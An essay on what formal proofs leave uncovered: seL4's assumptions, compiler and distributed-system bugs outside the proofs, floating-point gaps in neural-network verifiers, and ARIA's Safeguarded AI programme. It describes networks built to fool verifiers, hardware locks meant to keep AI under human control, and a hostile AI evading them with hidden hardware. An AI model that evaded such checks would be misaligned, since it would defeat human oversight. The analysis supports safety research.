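Suppose engineers prove that a lift's controller never opens the doors between floors. Their proof starts from a *model*, a mathematical description of the controller, the motor and the doors. It also needs a specification, such as "the doors stay closed unless the cabin is level with a floor", and some assumptions, such as that the floor sensor works. Even if the proof contains no mistakes, the lift can still be dangerous. The sensor may stick, the motor may respond more slowly than it does in the model, or the doors may close on a passenger, which the specification doesn't forbid.

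Both sides accept this but disagree about how much it matters. Some think a proof leaves engineers with a short list of things to check by other means. Others think the list can be short only for computers, and that nobody could write one for the harms people fear most from AI. Verified software has a long enough record to show what still goes wrong after a proof.

### A kernel and its list of assumptions

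seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls what each of them can use. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, reported in 2009 that they had proved its C code correct against an abstract specification. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which spells out the processor's instructions one by one. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines in Isabelle. The whole project, including design and new tools, took about 25 person-years.

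The original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel were all correct. The developers have since dropped the assumption about the compiler for some types of processor, because a tool now proves that the compiled instructions match the C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* warns that faults may remain in the assembly code, the start-up code and the cache-management code. People review those parts by hand.

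The proof also assumes that devices won't overwrite the kernel. A network card can often write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty or malicious card could do this. Whoever builds the system has to either block such access or trust the card.

seL4's *Fact Sheet* puts the proofs at 1.3 million lines today and reports no violation of a verified property since 2009. That is the project's own count, and it leaves out failures in anything unverified. Attackers provide a tougher test. Between 2012 and 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme that put seL4 and other verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, expert red teams, whose job was to attack the system, could not break the verified flight-control software.

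Users sometimes have to give something up to make an assumption true. seL4's proof that no program can learn information without permission used to require the kernel to have a fixed, built-in timetable that set how long each group of programs runs. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, reports that this made the guarantee hard to apply in practice. Its engineers changed the kernel and the proof so that a system can switch between timetables, with long turns during start-up and shorter ones afterwards. In August 2026 they completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. The proof still doesn't rule out a program learning something by timing operations.

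The Trustworthy Systems group compares a specification to a contract. A customer may have written something they didn't mean, or relied on assumptions that don't fit their situation. The group says that even then "at least you know where the problem is not", namely in the programmers' work.

### Bugs at the edge of the proof

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, and a fault in the compiler can make a correct program go wrong. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code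 for others.

One of these compilers, CompCert, came with a proof in Coq that its output behaves as the source code requires. The proof took about six person-years and 100,000 lines. Csmith found errors in CompCert, but they were outside the proof. Some were in the unverified front end, which first reads the program. Another came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the description left out this limit, so CompCert sometimes produced a number that didn't fit. The assembler, which runs next, then rejected the code.

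Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle part of every compiler they tested except CompCert, the part that rearranges code to make it faster. They report spending about six CPU-years on the search, in a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). The CompCert version under development in early 2011 was the only compiler that they did not find generating wrong code when they tested it with their tool, Csmith.

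Distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, show the same pattern. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that came with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Many of the bugs were serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes the researchers as finding all of them in the specifications, the verification tools, or the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the system to the operating system and the network. After more than eight months, the researchers had found no bug in the protocols, the verified rules by which the computers coordinate.

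MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, mentions that a specification can require too little. Suppose a customer asks a bank to transfer $100, the confirmation gets lost, and the customer's computer sends the request again. If the specification doesn't require the bank to carry out each request at most once, a server that transfers the money twice still meets the specification.

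We should expect a sound proof to rule out protocol bugs, but their absence is still useful evidence, because the proofs or the proof checkers could have been faulty. The 16 bugs show that a lot can go wrong in the small unverified part. They also make testing easier to plan, since testers can concentrate on the specification and the shim layer.

Fonseca and colleagues contrasted their result with known bugs in unverified systems, where the protocols themselves had errors. In a reply to Faria, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with systems whose makers spent the same resources on other techniques, such as testing. Neither the compiler study nor the study of distributed systems made that comparison. They show that proof works where people apply it, but not that it is the most efficient way to get reliable software.

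### When rounding breaks a proof

The verifiers in the previous section usually treat a network's arithmetic as exact. Computers store fractions in *floating point*, a format that keeps a limited number of significant digits. The common 32-bit version keeps about seven and cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216.

Suppose a car's network brakes for an obstacle only when one unit's sum is 1, and that unit adds three numbers: 1, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216. The exact answer is 1, and a computer that cancels the two large numbers first gets it. A computer that first adds 1 to 16,777,216 loses the 1 to rounding and gets 0. A proof in exact arithmetic would show that the car always brakes for obstacles, but a car whose computer adds in the second order never would.

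Some verifiers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that their own rounding errors don't exclude the exact answer. The car's rounding can still produce a result outside those bounds. If the verifier cancels the large numbers first, it calculates that the unit's output lies between 1 and 1. That range includes the exact answer, but not the 0 that the car computes.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier *theoretically sound* if its bounds cover the exact answer, and *practically sound* if they cover everything the deployed network might output. The paper describes networks that misled every verifier tested because they were designed to detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. The earlier *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that two verifiers could certify false claims.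 In one case, the researchers used an ordinary trained network and only had to search for suitable inputs.

The order of the arithmetic may change from run to run, because graphics processors divide a long sum among many small processors and combine the parts in whatever order they finish. *TAO* (2025) lists this among the reasons the same network can give slightly different results on the same input.

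Most networks have no unit like my car's, with its huge numbers, and a safety margin may be enough for them. In 32-bit arithmetic, each addition introduces an error of at most about one part in 17 million. If a unit adds a thousand numbers whose sizes total 10, its answer is off by at most about 0.0006, whatever order it adds them in. A proof that the result stays 0.01 above the danger level would still hold. With 16-bit arithmetic throughout, the bound on the error rises to about 5, and a margin of 0.01 would be far too small. Later layers can also magnify errors from earlier ones.

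*No Soundness in the Real World* concludes that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about the hardware and software that run the network. If the hardware and software always perform the operations in the same order, a verifier can follow that order and its rounding exactly. Moving the network to a different chip would then require a new proof. Work on the problem continues, for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

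The gap that floating-point arithmetic creates between a proof and the world can be fully described, unlike most such gaps, because the rules of floating-point arithmetic are public and exact. The difficulty is how much work it takes to account for them.

### Is there a model of the world to prove things about?

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 online essay that symbolic descriptions are incomplete once a system acts on the physical world, because physics, chemistry and biology "do not have anything like complete symbolic rule sets". Without such rules, nobody can state what an AI system's actions will do to people, let alone prove that those actions will do no harm.

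Omohundro replied that we do have complete rules for everyday physics. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's theory of gravity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. Engineers also have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits, supported by experiments.

Other participants in the discussion disagreed about this. One doubted that someone who knew only the fundamental laws could work out how water freezes under pressure, because scientists rely on measurements at each level to choose their approximations. Another replied that the approximations are mostly well understood, and that a computer of unlimited power could calculate the freezing point from the laws alone. He added that simulating even a single oxygen nucleus from those laws seemed far beyond today's supercomputers.

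Omohundro may be right about the laws, but that doesn't answer Dickson. A proof needs a model that someone can calculate with and a description of the starting state. Nobody has either for a human body at the level of particles. The engineering models are a better reply, since people build safe bridges with them. They work because engineers choose materials and shapes that the models describe well, and add safety margins for the rest.

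Harm is also hard to specify. One participant asked how to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server by sending it a series of ordinary requests. The specification would have to describe every other system on the internet, including its undiscovered faults. The participant thought it would be much harder to prove that a piece of DNA poses no indirect threat to human biology.

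### Narrower targets

A participant asked Omohundro whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. He said he wanted instead to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, so that software has no security holes, hardware doesn't leak secrets, and people keep control over the chips that AI runs on.

Omohundro and Tegmark's proposals include hardware with built-in locks. A chip might do a fixed amount of computing and then stop until it receives a new permit with a valid digital signature. Proving that the chip never exceeds its allowance without a permit doesn't require a definition of harm, because the claim is about a circuit. The proof would assume that attackers can't forge signatures or rewire the chip.

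Chip designers already prove small circuits correct, such as those for division, but they still test whole chips by simulating them. Omohundro expects AI to extend proof to whole chips by turning the engineers' informal reasons into formal proofs. Part of the groundwork was still missing in 2026. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, points out that processor makers typically describe their instructions in hundreds of pages of prose. Ambiguities in the prose show up when two chips behave differently.

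A DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order, could also have a lock. Its makers could prove that it never produces a sequence on a list of known dangers, or anything within a stated number of letters of one. This claim is about strings of letters, so it is much easier to prove than a claim about biology. But experts still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the proof gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that they don't know about.

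Locks also protect only the machines that have them. A participant objected that a hostile AI could build its own hardware in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this was "potentially huge" and said his designs for a lasting solution require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure. Getting everyone to use it is a political problem.

### World models with error bounds

Dalrymple and his co-authors give a more ambitious answer, in which the world model can be a conservative abstraction that covers everything that might really happen without being exact. The specification then sets a limit on risk. Ammann's example in *Safeguarded AI* is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing.

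Suppose an AI system manages a refrigerator full of vaccines, which spoil if the mains power fails while the backup generator is broken. Experts can't give exact probabilities, but they agree that the chance of a mains failure in any month is between 1% and 3%, and the chance of a broken generator is between 1% and 2%.

1. If the two faults are independent, the chance of both is at most 3% of 2%, or 0.06%.
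2. They may not be independent, since a flood could cause both. If we assume nothing about how they are related, the chance of both is at most 2%, because it can't exceed the chance of a broken generator.

Not knowing the numbers and connections makes the second bound over 30 times looser, but it still holds for floods, storms and any other common cause, including ones that nobody thought of.

However, the vaccines could also spoil because a cleaner unplugs the refrigerator, which the model leaves out and neither bound covers. We could add an event called "anything else", but we would need a limit on its probability, and no proof can supply one. Records of similar refrigerators might, if nothing important has changed since they were collected.

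Ammann's thesis therefore includes monitors that check whether new observations still fit the model. A thermometer would show the vaccines getting warm, whatever the cause, and staff could move them in time because a refrigerator warms up slowly. A monitor is less useful when harm is the first sign of a cause missing from the model.

### The British programme in 2026

ARIA set up its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as its first director, to try this approach. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do useful work in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials with mathematical safety guarantees. The organizers hoped that governments would then agree to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

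The plan has changed substantially. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialized AI for the programme because ordinary AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has taken over as director, says a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

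Some of the original work continues. ARIA lists 22 theory projects meant to produce languages for world models, including ways to express uncertainty and to "soundly over approximate" a real situation. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Neither the thesis nor the web page reports a deployed physical system with a proven limit on its risk.

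The new focus is eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The call for proposals described proposed eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and prove a component, one for an independent red team to attack it, and one to review the results. ARIA wants a red team because the specification and the list of possible attacks may be incomplete, and assumptions may fail in use. The projects run until November 2027, so it is too early to judge them.

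Dickson's claim remains largely untested, because ARIA retreated from physical systems before its projects there could succeed or fail on a large scale. ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. But the programme has moved to the area where models are easiest to write. In its call, ARIA uses "pure cyber" to mean attacks that work only by sending bits to a computer, and it argues that defenders can describe every possible route for these attacks.

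### What faster proof search can repair

AI has already made proofs much easier to produce, as the verified xv6 kernel and the programming-contest results showed, and faster search can supply missing invariants and lemmas. AI also lets engineers prove some of the assumptions their proofs depend on. The seL4 developers proved theirs about the compiler, and others could do the same for start-up code, the shim layers of distributed systems or the rounding in a neural network.

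AI can also help with specifications, though with weaker guarantees. It can look for strange cases that a specification allows and ask people whether they meant to allow them. It would probably have spotted the bank that pays twice. But a checker can't confirm that the list of strange cases is complete, or that people gave the right answers. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme aims to help people examine them.

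One of Dalrymple's proposed targets was a verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations and waterworks. Suppose its makers prove that it lets through only correctly formed commands from someone with a valid password. An attacker then tricks an employee into revealing the password and sends a correctly formed command to open a valve. The firewall lets it through, as the specification requires, so further proof search would not have found a mistake. Another rule could forbid opening that valve when the reservoir is full, but to write it, someone has to know that doing so is dangerous.

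ARIA's call uses "pure cyber" for attacks made through code alone, which excludes those that depend on deceived employees, compromised suppliers and the like. It cites estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so the excluded kinds account for more than half.
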